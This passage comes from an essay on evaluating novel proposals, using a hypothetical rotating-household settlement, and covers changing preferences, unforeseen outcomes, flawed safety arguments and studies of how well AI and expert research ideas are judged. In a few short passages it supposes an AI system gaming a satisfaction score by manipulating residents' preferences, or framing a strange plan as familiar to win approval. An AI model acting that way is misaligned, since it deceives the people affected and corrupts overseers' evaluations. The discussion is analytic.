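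These arguments seem to support different conclusions. The earlier verdict is the better guide to whether the council had the right to go ahead, so the council wronged the tenants by overriding their vote, even if most of them came to thrive. But the later verdict is the better guide to whether life in the settlement is good, and another town considering a similar plan would be foolish to ignore what the residents say.

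The later verdict is therefore the better measure of whether an approval was reliable, provided it meets the conditions above. But the comparison with the flats still matters, because if people would have been just as content with whichever home they got, their endorsement can't show which was better. An evaluator then has to rely on other evidence, such as health or how many people leave.

### Deciding for other people

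An evaluator who approves a settlement for other people can't decide by consulting their own present and future preferences. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, ask whether people who foresee a change in their preferences should rely only on the earlier ones or defer partly to the later ones. They think the question is especially pressing for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. A donor who pays for a programme that changes what its recipients value has to decide which of the recipients' values to serve, and the donor's own tastes seem irrelevant.

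Curiosity about a new life is an even poorer basis for the decision, though Paul accepts it as a reason when people choose for themselves. *Choosing to be changed* argues that when a choice directly affects others, the chooser's reasons should often be ones those people could accept. In its main example, a doctor named Julia decides whether to leave a small English town to work in a war-torn part of Syria. Her patients could accept her commitment to helping people in need as a reason for going, but they would have less cause to accept her wish to find out who she would become. The 210 tenants could likewise reject, as a reason, a council's wish to see how the experiment turns out.

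Paul could answer that self-interest would be just as bad a reason for the council, so the objection isn't specific to curiosity. That is fair, but curiosity is still a bad reason to impose a new life on someone else.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Akhlaghi's view that people have a moral duty not to interfere when others choose transformative experiences for themselves. By going ahead, the council took that choice away from its tenants. Children can't yet make such choices, so somebody else has to. Parents of deaf children, for example, ideally decide about cochlear implants before the child is about three. A child who grows up among hearing people may become a very different person from one who grows up in a deaf community, and neither can easily judge the life they didn't have. Parents can at least talk to adults from both communities, but the council would have no adults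 who grew up in the settlement to ask.

The decision may also determine who is born. Regrouping would change which residents met and had children together, so most children born there would never have existed if the council had built flats. If their lives are worth living, they can hardly complain that the settlement made them worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

Their parents' endorsement becomes less informative too. Pettigrew adapts a case from Elizabeth Harman in which Deborah has a virus and is deciding when to become pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child without that risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love her child and be glad she didn't wait, but that is a bad reason not to wait. Parents in the settlement would also be glad of whatever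 brought them their own children, even if regrouping was bad for families. An evaluator would learn more by asking how well the children's lives go, and whether they can leave as adults, than by asking whether anyone wishes they had never been born.

### When an AI system helps to form the preferences

AI systems can influence the preferences that people later use to judge them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that choosing an option can raise people's opinion of it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. People will often have weak or uncertain preferences about an unprecedented outcome, so the system that proposes it may influence their values more than it would on a familiar question.

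Kanwal and Tran build on work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, who treat a person's preferences as something an AI system's actions can change. Carroll and colleagues found that common training methods each implicitly favour preferences from a different moment. Methods that learn from people's actions favour the preferences people had when they acted. Reinforcement learning from human feedback favours the judgements people give after the interaction. Recommender systems favour whatever holds people's attention now.

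Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule, which permits a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might have. If doing nothing means ordinary flats, the settlement fails, because it scores 20 under the tenants' original values and the flats score 60. But doing nothing always passes, and Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would probably recommend doing nothing in most real situations.

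Their own proposal, constructive alignment, accepts that AI systems will change what people want and tries to limit how they do so. A system should improve people's well-being, but only in ways that meet five constraints. It should not set a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values against one another. The person should endorse the result when looking back. The system should not shift their preferences too far or too fast, and should not make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

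The looking-back constraint uses the person's preferences at the end of the period, so a system could satisfy it by remaking the person. The limit on influence is meant to prevent this. If θₜ stands for someone's preferences at time t, and d measures the distance between two sets of preferences, the rule is:

sum over t of d(expected θₜ with the system, expected θₜ under a baseline) ≤ B

B is the total influence the designers allow, and a separate limit applies at each step. The baseline is how the person's preferences would have developed otherwise, which for the tenants might mean how they would have developed in ordinary flats. A strict limit would rule out the settlement if it changed people a lot, even when they changed because they had learned something true. A loose limit might let the council's AI persuade the tenants to agree.

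Kanwal and Tran don't test the framework on a real system, and they leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline for later work. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. Designers therefore still have to decide which changes count as improvements, the same question on which the tenants and their later selves disagree.

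In the settlement, the AI system would also decide who lives with whom. If its developers scored it on residents' satisfaction, it could raise its score by improving the residents' lives, or by placing each doubter among enthusiasts until the doubts went away. The ten-year survey might look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need records of how the system formed groups, and some groups formed without it for comparison.

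## Possibilities nobody has thought of and arguments that may be wrong

Even an evaluator whose values never changed would have to predict what a proposal would lead to. Past cases usually help, because they show what can happen and how often it does. Without them, the evaluator needs a list of possible outcomes and an argument about how likely each one is. The list may omit the outcome that matters most, and the argument may contain a mistake, often an omitted possibility.

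### Lists that leave something out

In the 1920s Australians released a moth to eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, imagine a conservationist who considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus. It hasn't occurred to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. The real release ended well, but some other attempts to control Australian pests by introducing another species did not.

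Awareness growth occurs when someone starts to consider a possibility they had not thought of before. Sometimes this adds an outcome missing from the list. For example, planners of the settlement with no permanent households might realise that residents could lie to the AI system about who they get along with, to influence the next regrouping. Awareness growth can also divide a listed outcome into versions that differ in value. "Children adapt to moving" could mean that they make close friends everywhere, or that they stop making close friends because they expect to lose them.

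People can expect to discover possibilities they haven't thought of, even though they can't predict which ones. Steele and Stefánsson think this expectation is reasonable when a situation is new or unusually complex, especially if similar situations have surprised the person before.

The forum post *Unawareness as a computational constraint* is more optimistic about completing the list. It treats unawareness as a lack of time to work out what known facts imply. A chess player, for example, knows the rules but can't follow every line of play. On this model, people can keep deliberating until the chance that they have missed something is as low as they like. This seems right for some gaps in the settlement plan, since people can ask who looks after a child whose parent is in hospital on regrouping day without any new evidence. But they can't learn how children react to their twentieth household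 just by thinking longer if nobody has observed it.

### Giving "something else" a value

An evaluator who expects a list of possible outcomes to be incomplete can add a catch-all, "something else", for whatever is missing. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate this with solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried it on the scale needed to counter climate change. A policymaker might prefer geoengineering under every possibility she can name and still reject it because of possible outcomes she hasn't thought of.

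The same method works for the settlement. The table uses the values from the earlier worked example.

| Option | Settlement would go well | Settlement would go badly in a foreseen way | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 10 | −4 | ? |
| Ordinary flats | 2 | 2 | ? |

If the two listed outcomes are equally likely, the settlement is worth 3 before counting the catch-all, which is 1 more than the flats. Let q be the probability of something else, and d the settlement's advantage over the flats if it happens. The settlement's overall advantage is then:

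(1 − q) × 1 + q × d

The flats are the better choice when d is below −9 if q is 0.1, or below about −2.3 if q is 0.3. The decision can therefore depend on two numbers that the evaluator has little basis for choosing.

Both rows, approval and refusal, need a question mark, because refusing a proposal can also have consequences that nobody has thought of. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904, when some people thought imported coal was a workable alternative. The decision-makers didn't consider that coal, the older technology, would contribute to climate change, which turned out to be one of the best reasons for choosing hydropower.

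Economists and philosophers disagree about how to value the catch-all, which stands for the possibilities nobody has thought of. In the theory Karni and Vierø developed in *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014), people assign value to consequences they can't imagine and that may not exist. Steele and Stefánsson read that value as reflecting how much a person likes surprises. Paul would similarly allow only the value of discovery. Steele and Stefánsson think people can also draw on past experience. For example, a policymaker might give the catch-all for geoengineering a negative value because major new technologies have disrupted nature and society in unforeseen ways.

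Steele and Stefánsson also describe people who go to a film festival hoping to discover kinds of film they have never heard of. Experience seems a better basis for valuing unknown possibilities than this taste for surprises, particularly when an evaluator is choosing for three hundred other people. But an evaluator who compares the settlement to past communes may get a different value from one who compares it to past housing reforms, and the method provides no way to decide which comparison is right.

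Steele and Stefánsson propose a consistency test. People's current probabilities should equal the average of the probabilities they expect they might have after their awareness grows, weighted by how likely they think each result is. If an evaluator expects a month of consultation to make the settlement look riskier on balance, she should already consider it riskier than she does. The test doesn't determine how risky she should consider it. It also doesn't apply if what she learns would change her values, as living in the settlement might.

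People also tend to give too little probability to the catch-all category, "all other causes". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, studied this using fault trees, which are diagrams engineers use to show the different ways something can fail. When some branches are missing, people should move the full probability of those branches to "all other causes", but they move only part of it. For example, if the missing branches accounted for 40% of failures, "all other causes" should rise by 40 percentage points, but people might raise it by only 15. A short list of risks can therefore make a proposal look safer than a long one would, which matters if the system that makes the proposal also writes the list.

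### The worst case so far

Evaluators often estimate the worst possible outcome by looking up the worst one that has happened before. The writer Nassim Taleb named this error the Lucretius problem, after a Roman poet who wrote that a fool believes the tallest mountain he has seen is the tallest there is. *The Lucretius Problem* quotes Taleb's objection that the worst past disaster can't be an upper limit, because it was itself worse than anything before it. One of his examples is the Fukushima nuclear plant, which failed when a tsunami struck in 2011. He says its builders had designed it to survive the worst earthquake on record.

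The logic doesn't depend on any theory of how disasters are distributed. As *A Simple Black Swan Proof* points out, either the worst event ever has already happened or it hasn't, so it must be at least as bad as the worst so far. A little probability theory shows how often records fall. If n past events and the next one all come from the same unchanging process, and no two are equally bad, the chance that the next is the worst yet is:

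1 / (n + 1)

After nine floods, the tenth has a 10% chance of being the worst so far. The first event of any kind has a 100% chance, since there are no earlier ones to compare it with.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, see unknown harms as an obstacle to regulating advanced AI the way governments regulate medicines. Drug regulators know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how likely they are. Carpenter notes in an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that medicine took a century or more to reach this point. AI regulators have no comparable list of harms, and capable systems may cause harm in new ways, so the process that produces disasters may be changing.

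Carpenter's remedy is "speculative pathology", in which people and AI systems write detailed accounts of harms that have never happened, even if nobody can attach probabilities to them. War games and fiction could contribute. This should add to the list of possible harms, but the list is still limited to what the writers think of. Carpenter and Ezell note that stress tests run before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, even though falling prices were easy to imagine. They also warn against adopting the strictest possible rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world. An evaluator should consider how people would respond to a disaster as well as how it might begin.

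### When the argument is wrong

Suppose an evaluator has a good list and a report which calculates that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the harm and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

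Say the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the chance of harm is one in a hundred if it is. Then:

- **If the argument is sound:** 0.000000001 × 0.999, or about one in a billion
- **If the argument is flawed:** 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000

The total risk is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so a calculation that gave a smaller figure would hardly lower the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the odds of a black-hole disaster at a particle collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. With that number in place of the report's figure, the total in the example would still be about one in 100,000.

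A chance of one in a thousand that an argument is flawed may be generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers never reach the point of retraction. They divide the possible errors into three kinds:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old from its temperature and how it conducts heat. Nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which also heats the planet.
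- **Model.** Designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.
- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Kelvin and the bomb designers both failed to consider every possibility. Kelvin could not have found what he was missing by thinking harder about heat, but the bomb designers might have caught their omission.

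One objection is that doubt about an argument could just as easily lower the estimated risk as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but when an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, almost any other estimate will be higher.

They add that the correction matters most for very small risks, since it might only raise a 10% risk to 10.001%. That is true when an argument is unlikely to be flawed, but forecasts about an unfamiliar way of life are much less secure than physics. Suppose that, according to a report, the settlement has a 5% chance of seriously harming its children. If there is a 20% chance that the report's reasoning is flawed, and a 40% chance of harm in that case, the total chance of harm is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%, more than double the report's figure.

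### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to high-energy particle colliders. Some people feared that one collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. In 1999 Dar and colleagues put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. They based this on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space, and stars have survived them.

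The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is over a million times the calculated risk.

In 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in this kind of reasoning. If collisions destroyed planets, observers would remain only on the planets that happened to survive, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Experts had missed this flaw in the safety case, but correcting for it revealed no danger. After the correction, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

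Ord and colleagues considered how small the risk of the Large Hadron Collider destroying the Earth would have to be if society accepted up to 1,000 expected deaths, a limit they chose for illustration. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a number that low, and concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final.

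A defender of the collider could answer that most flaws in a safety argument don't conceal a disaster, as the 2005 correction illustrates. A chance below 0.15% might then be quite plausible. But someone would need to make that further argument and check it.

### Does this count against everything new?

No argument for safety is certain, but Ord and colleagues argue that the formula still doesn't forbid harmless acts such as dropping a pencil. They say that nobody knows of any way that dropping it could destroy the world, and that keeping hold of it seems just as likely to do so, so the two tiny risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar worry, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, that anyone could block an action by describing a large enough disaster. It defends using rough probabilities on the grounds that people have no alternative when they must choose, and that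 doing nothing is just one of their options.

Refusal therefore needs the same examination as approval. If a council rejects the settlement, the people who would have lived there will live somewhere else, and the argument that they will be all right there may also be flawed. But the risks need not cancel out as they do for the pencil. Millions of people have lived in ordinary flats, so people are less likely to have missed a serious harm from flats than one from regular regrouping. This counts somewhat against the settlement, though it would count for less if the alternative were also new. Refusing geoengineering, for instance, would mean living with a climate that is moving beyond what people have experienced.

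Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own argument for using it. They suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should accept a report's figure of one in a billion. If their method would raise the figure to one in a million, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's.

### When a second argument helps

A second argument reduces the risk most when it can fail only for different reasons than the first. In the example above, suppose two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent. The chance that both are flawed is then one in a million. If the chance of harm is still one in a hundred when both are flawed, the total risk falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 90 million.

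Now suppose that half of each argument's chance of being flawed comes from one shared assumption. If s is the chance that this assumption is false, and r is the chance that each argument fails for some reason of its own, then:

P(both flawed) = s + (1 − s) × r²

If s and r are both 0.0005, the chance that both arguments fail is still about one in 2,000. The total risk falls only to about one in 200,000, and ten more arguments based on the same assumption would hardly lower it further.

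The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments about black holes. Several theories imply that any black hole the collider made would evaporate almost at once. If black holes did not evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, in which case those made by cosmic rays would already have shown whether they were dangerous. Finally, if neutral, stable black holes could consume the Earth quickly, they would also have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. The argument from stars would still hold if the theory of evaporation were wrong, because it relies on observations. But all three arguments depend on physicists' understanding of how black holes behave, so their flaws are not completely independent.

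Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team assess a risk while another tries to show that it is real. Repeating a calculation would catch arithmetic mistakes, but anyone who repeated Kelvin's would have got the same wrong age for the Earth. A team trying to show that a risk is real has more reason to question the theory behind the calculation.

The council might receive separate reports on the settlement from a psychologist, an economist and a team that simulated its first ten years. If all three assume that residents will tell the AI system honestly whom they get along with, the council can learn little from their agreement about what would happen if residents lied. A fourth report that dropped this assumption would be more useful than several more that kept it.

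## How well experts pick out novel ideas that work

Researchers can measure how often evaluators misjudge novel ideas only if someone then tries the ideas, including those that looked bad. Few fields allow this, because most novel ideas take years to try. Research on AI systems is an exception, since one person can often try an idea in a few weeks and measure how well it works.

### Ratings before and after the work

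*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports the fullest comparison. It builds on an earlier study in which experts and an AI system proposed research ideas on the same topics and reviewers rated the written proposals. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce social bias or to make a model's confidence match its accuracy. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel and expected them to work better.

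In the new study, 43 researchers carried out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher named topics they knew and received a random idea from those topics, without learning where it came from. They spent an average of 103 hours writing code, running experiments and describing the results in a short paper. They could change details such as the data, but not the method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the ideas' sources, scored the finished projects from 1 to 10.

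| Measure | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The first effectiveness score is a forecast, and the second is based on the experiments' results. On the scale for finished projects, 6 means that a method is noticeably better than existing ones on some tests, and 3 means that it is mostly no better. The AI ideas therefore looked useful before they were tested but gave mixed results at best.

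Scores for AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas had higher final scores on all four, but when each idea is counted once, chance could easily explain the differences. Most of these differences become significant if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent, because they all depend on how that project went. So reviewers clearly overestimated the AI ideas, but the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

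Early scores were also a poor guide to which ideas within each group would do well. For effectiveness, the correlation between early and late scores was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. For excitement, the correlation among AI ideas was −0.32, so ideas that scored higher early tended to score lower later, though with only 24 ideas this could be chance.

### What the first reviewers missed

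Many of the first reviewers had rated ideas on the assumption that they would work. One called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" and said the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished projects almost always discussed the results. They also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measurements and high computing costs, which the first reviewers had rarely considered.

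Six of the AI proposals included plans for people to judge the output, but the researchers used automatic grading instead to save time and money. A major reason the first reviewers were excited about one of the six was the chance to work with native speakers. Leaving out all six ideas didn't change the study's conclusions.

*IdeaScientist* (2026) notes that a project's results also depend on the skill of whoever carries it out. Random assignment keeps skill from consistently favouring AI or human ideas, and reviewers found the projects about equally faithful to the original proposals. But a good idea can still fail because of one researcher's mistakes, which would lower the correlations and make the first reviewers look less accurate than they were. Researchers also spent less time on AI ideas than on human ones (94 hours against 113), which may explain a little of the fall.

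Random errors by individual reviewers probably don't explain the average fall of 1.88 points in effectiveness. Nobody chose these 24 ideas for their high ratings, so overestimates and underestimates should have roughly cancelled out. Something about the AI proposals seems to have made reviewers in general expect too much. If so, averaging more reviewers' ratings wouldn't have corrected the error.

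A proposal can also become more appealing without any new evidence that it works. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) compared ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites of them. In ten of 26 pairs, a judge who saw only the text preferred the rewrite, and giving the judge access to related literature didn't prevent this. Some of the rewrites might have worked better than the originals.

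### Studies of newer AI systems

The AI ideas came from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. A current model might produce better ideas, which would shrink the fall in scores, or describe weak ones more persuasively, which would enlarge it. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the whole study with a new model, having people rate its ideas before anyone tried them. Later studies have mostly compared the results of AI and human ideas without first having people rate the ideas.

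Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to propose a way to train a known fault, such as deception, out of AI models. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the same faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that people had submitted ideas for. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. The standard was demanding, because a method had to improve results on every test to score above zero, but the results still show how often experts' own ideas fail.

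The comparison favoured the AI agents because they could revise their methods after seeing results and the people could not. The AI score was also the best of about 150, and Chen and colleagues warn that picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. An evaluator who picks the highest-rated of many proposals faces the same problem.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well AI models and human experts choose experiments when a separate AI system does the programming. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same result as the best expert in less than half the computing time. None of the 540 final model submissions that the researchers examined had a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. Participants could learn from each result during the test, which someone approving a plan in advance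 can't do.

Evidence on the likely impact of AI ideas is less direct. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) estimated impact from citations to similar papers. AI ideas scored 21.3% lower on average than human papers that built on the same starting points. However, among human papers the estimate correlated only weakly with actual citations (0.155), so it gives little information about any single idea.

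### Choosing the better of two ideas

Scores out of ten might be inaccurate partly because reviewers use the scale differently. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, avoided this by asking experts which of two ideas had worked better. They took pairs of ideas from published papers, removed the results, and recruited 25 experts to judge 45 pairs. Five experts with relevant experience judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it.

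By majority vote, the experts picked the better idea in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, which is no better than chance. Using only the best expert on each topic raised this to 60.0%, but the researchers identified those experts by their scores on the same pairs, so the figure overstates their accuracy. A language model the researchers had trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs was right 64.4% of the time.

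With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be between about 34% and 64%, and luck could explain some of the model's lead. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult pairs. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, the model was right 77% of the time, and experts might also have done better there.

Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% or so expected from five people tossing coins. The coin-toss figure is above 50% because each person's vote helps decide the majority. The experts therefore had little shared knowledge that combining their votes could bring out. Mathematical complexity also often misled them into choosing the more complex idea when the simpler one had worked better.

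A 2026 follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, suggests that a description can contain useful clues to whether an idea will work, even if experts reading it fail to use them. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan built a set of 11,488 pairs of ideas from public rankings of AI methods. A small model trained on most of these pairs picked the more successful idea in 77.1% of the rest, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a much larger model without that training.

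The outcomes of unpublished ideas may be harder to predict. When Wen and colleagues tested their model on ideas from Si's study, it was right in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%) about whether an idea would beat an existing method. That is well below its 77% accuracy on published ideas, though the sample is small and all the ideas were about prompting.

### Lower scores for novel proposals

The first reviewers in Si's study expected too much of the AI ideas, which they also considered more novel. Research on grant committees and companies has more often found that evaluators mark novel ideas down.

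Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied this in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned each of 142 researchers 15 of the 150 anonymous proposals to score for likely impact from 1 to 10. They measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

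After the researchers controlled for features such as topic and the author's publication record, the most novel proposals scored about 2.67 points lower than the least novel, or roughly one standard deviation of all the scores. Most of this effect came from the most novel fifth of proposals. At low levels of novelty, a small increase in novelty raised scores. Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, perhaps because they could see more of the problems.

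Boudreau and colleagues interpret evaluators' lower scores for very novel proposals as a bias. But they had no measure of the proposals' true quality, so they can't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

Other research links the reaction to novelty itself. In *We already knew there's a bias against creativity*, Swift reports that Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo found that even people who said they wanted creative ideas associated them with words such as "poison" and "agony". *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a review of how organisations choose ideas, says that people who endorse creative thinking may still link novelty with impracticality and uncertainty. These associations could influence decisions, but they don't show how often people reject ideas that would have worked. *Does familiarity with an idea bias its evaluation?* reports that evaluators prefer ideas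 they personally know, regardless of the ideas' quality or how novel they are to others.

Justin Berg's 2016 study compared circus professionals' predictions of how well new acts would do with audiences against how the acts actually did. People who created acts were better than managers at judging other people's novel acts, but not their own. *Why The Ideas We Overlook Are Often The Most Creative* (Dean, 2026) describes Berg's later finding that people can miss the potential of their own early ideas because those ideas are still abstract. Someone who has built unusual communities might therefore judge the settlement plan better than an official who has only approved housing, as long as the plan isn't their own.

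### How both errors can occur together

Evaluators can underrate novel proposals on average and still overrate the ones they approve. A simple model shows how. Suppose that the true value of proposals, V, has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whether they are familiar or not. An evaluator's rating, R, is the true value plus an error:

R = V + e

The errors average 0, with a standard deviation, σ, of 0.5 for familiar proposals and 2 for unfamiliar ones. The evaluator approves any proposal rated 3 or higher.

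A high rating can come from high value or from a lucky error, and luck explains more of it when errors are usually large. If values and errors both follow the normal bell curve, the expected value of a proposal with rating R is:

E[V | R] = R / (1 + σ²)

For a rating of 3 this gives:

- **Familiar proposal:** 3 / 1.25 = 2.4
- **Unfamiliar proposal:** 3 / 5 = 0.6

About a quarter of the unfamiliar proposals with this rating are worse than the average proposal, compared with almost none of the familiar ones.

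Larger rating errors also make unfamiliar proposals more likely to be approved. About 9.0% of them get the required rating of 3 or more, compared with 0.36% of familiar ones, so they are approved about 25 times as often. Even if only one proposal in ten is unfamiliar, unfamiliar proposals make up nearly three-quarters of those approved.

Now suppose that the evaluator distrusts novelty and subtracts a fixed penalty from every unfamiliar proposal's rating.

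| Penalty for unfamiliarity | Unfamiliar proposals that pass | Pass rate relative to familiar ones | Average rating of those that pass | Their average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 25 times | 4.04 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 3.7% | 10 times | 3.89 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 3.5 times | 3.78 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 0.36% | Equal | 3.69 | 1.34 |

With a penalty of 1, the average unfamiliar proposal gets a rating one point too low. But unfamiliar proposals still pass ten times as often as familiar ones, and the unfamiliar proposals that pass have an average rating of 3.89 and an average true value of 0.98. A penalty of 3 makes the pass rates equal, but the approved unfamiliar proposals still have on average half the true value of the approved familiar ones, which average 2.68.

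The penalty also causes evaluators to reject more good proposals. An unfamiliar proposal with a true value of 3 has a 50% chance of passing without a penalty and a 31% chance with a penalty of 1. Innovators could therefore be right to complain that committees reject good ideas, even if committees are also right to regret their boldest approvals.

The model doesn't fully explain Si's results. In the model, evaluators' errors cancel out across unselected proposals, but Si's AI ideas lost almost two points on average without being selected for high ratings, so evaluators had overrated them on average. A system that learns to produce proposals people approve of may cause this kind of overrating, which would add to the overrating caused by selection.

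### Do evaluators make larger errors about novel proposals?

The 25-fold difference depends on the assumption that errors are four times as large for unfamiliar proposals. Evidence from the grant competition does not support this assumption. Boudreau and colleagues found that scores for the most novel proposals were no more spread out than scores for other proposals. Their estimate is consistent with errors that are at most about 12% more spread out at the highest level of novelty.

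In research outside science, by contrast, Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot found across five studies that people disagree more about the value of less familiar things (University of Utah, *The fate of novel ideas*). Experts and film enthusiasts at the Sundance festival varied more in their ratings of novel films. Other participants, who rated business pitches from the television programme *Shark Tank*, also disagreed more about the 250 most novel pitches than about the 250 least novel. People then took the disagreement as a bad sign and became less willing to support the ideas.

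The grant proposals may have been more familiar than the films and business ideas, because a new combination of medical keywords can still lead to an ordinary experiment. Evaluators may also respond to uncertainty in different ways. When they can't judge an idea, some might follow a strong first impression, like the evaluator in the model. Others might give it a score near the middle, which would rarely be high enough for an unfamiliar proposal to pass. The first reviewers in Si's study don't seem to have been cautious in this way, since they scored the AI ideas higher than the human ones for expected effectiveness.

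### Discounting approval by unfamiliarity

If errors do grow with unfamiliarity, one remedy is to move a rating closer to the average when the proposal is less familiar. Let μ be the average true value of proposals of this kind, and b the average error in their ratings, which is positive if evaluators are too generous and negative if they are too harsh. If true values still have a standard deviation of 1, the corrected estimate is:

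μ + (R − b − μ) / (1 + σ²)

When μ and b are both 0, this reduces to the earlier formula, so an unfamiliar proposal's rating of 3 becomes 0.6 and a rating of −3 becomes −0.6. Strong dislike of an unfamiliar proposal is therefore weak evidence, just as strong approval is. A fixed penalty would instead make a low rating even lower.

The discount makes unfamiliar proposals harder to approve, but it doesn't rule them all out. If evaluators require an expected value of at least 0.5, an unfamiliar proposal needs a rating of 2.5 and a familiar one needs about 0.63. About 13% of unfamiliar proposals and 29% of familiar ones would pass. If a mistake would be very harmful, evaluators might require an expected value of 2.4. An unfamiliar proposal would then need a rating of 12, which only about one in 25 million would get, so a single rating could almost never justify approving one.

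The result also depends on μ, the average value of unfamiliar ways of living. If μ is −1, a rating of 3 for the settlement with no permanent households becomes −1 + 4/5 = −0.2, slightly worse than the average familiar proposal. Evaluators who compare the plan with different past schemes will choose different values of μ, as with the value of "something else" earlier.

Some evaluators already allow for their own uncertainty. Suppose someone's first impression of the settlement is a 3, but they report 0.6 because they know how unreliable that impression is. Dividing by 5 again would give 0.12, which counts the same doubt twice. Organisers could avoid this by asking separately for an impression and a margin of error, but people may not know how large their errors usually are.

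Someone also has to decide how unfamiliar a proposal is, and an AI system that gains from approval could present a strange plan as a small change to an ordinary one. Boudreau and colleagues suggest giving evaluators an objective measure of novelty, such as their keyword method. This would be harder to influence than an impression, but it could still miss what is new about a proposal. For example, "shared housing" and "childcare" often appear together, so the settlement could score as familiar, although its new feature is how often the households change.

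### Where an estimate of the errors could come from

The best evidence would be a large set of early ratings with later results for the same proposals, grouped by how familiar they were. In the model, the correlation r between ratings and true values determines the size of the errors:

σ = √(1/r² − 1)

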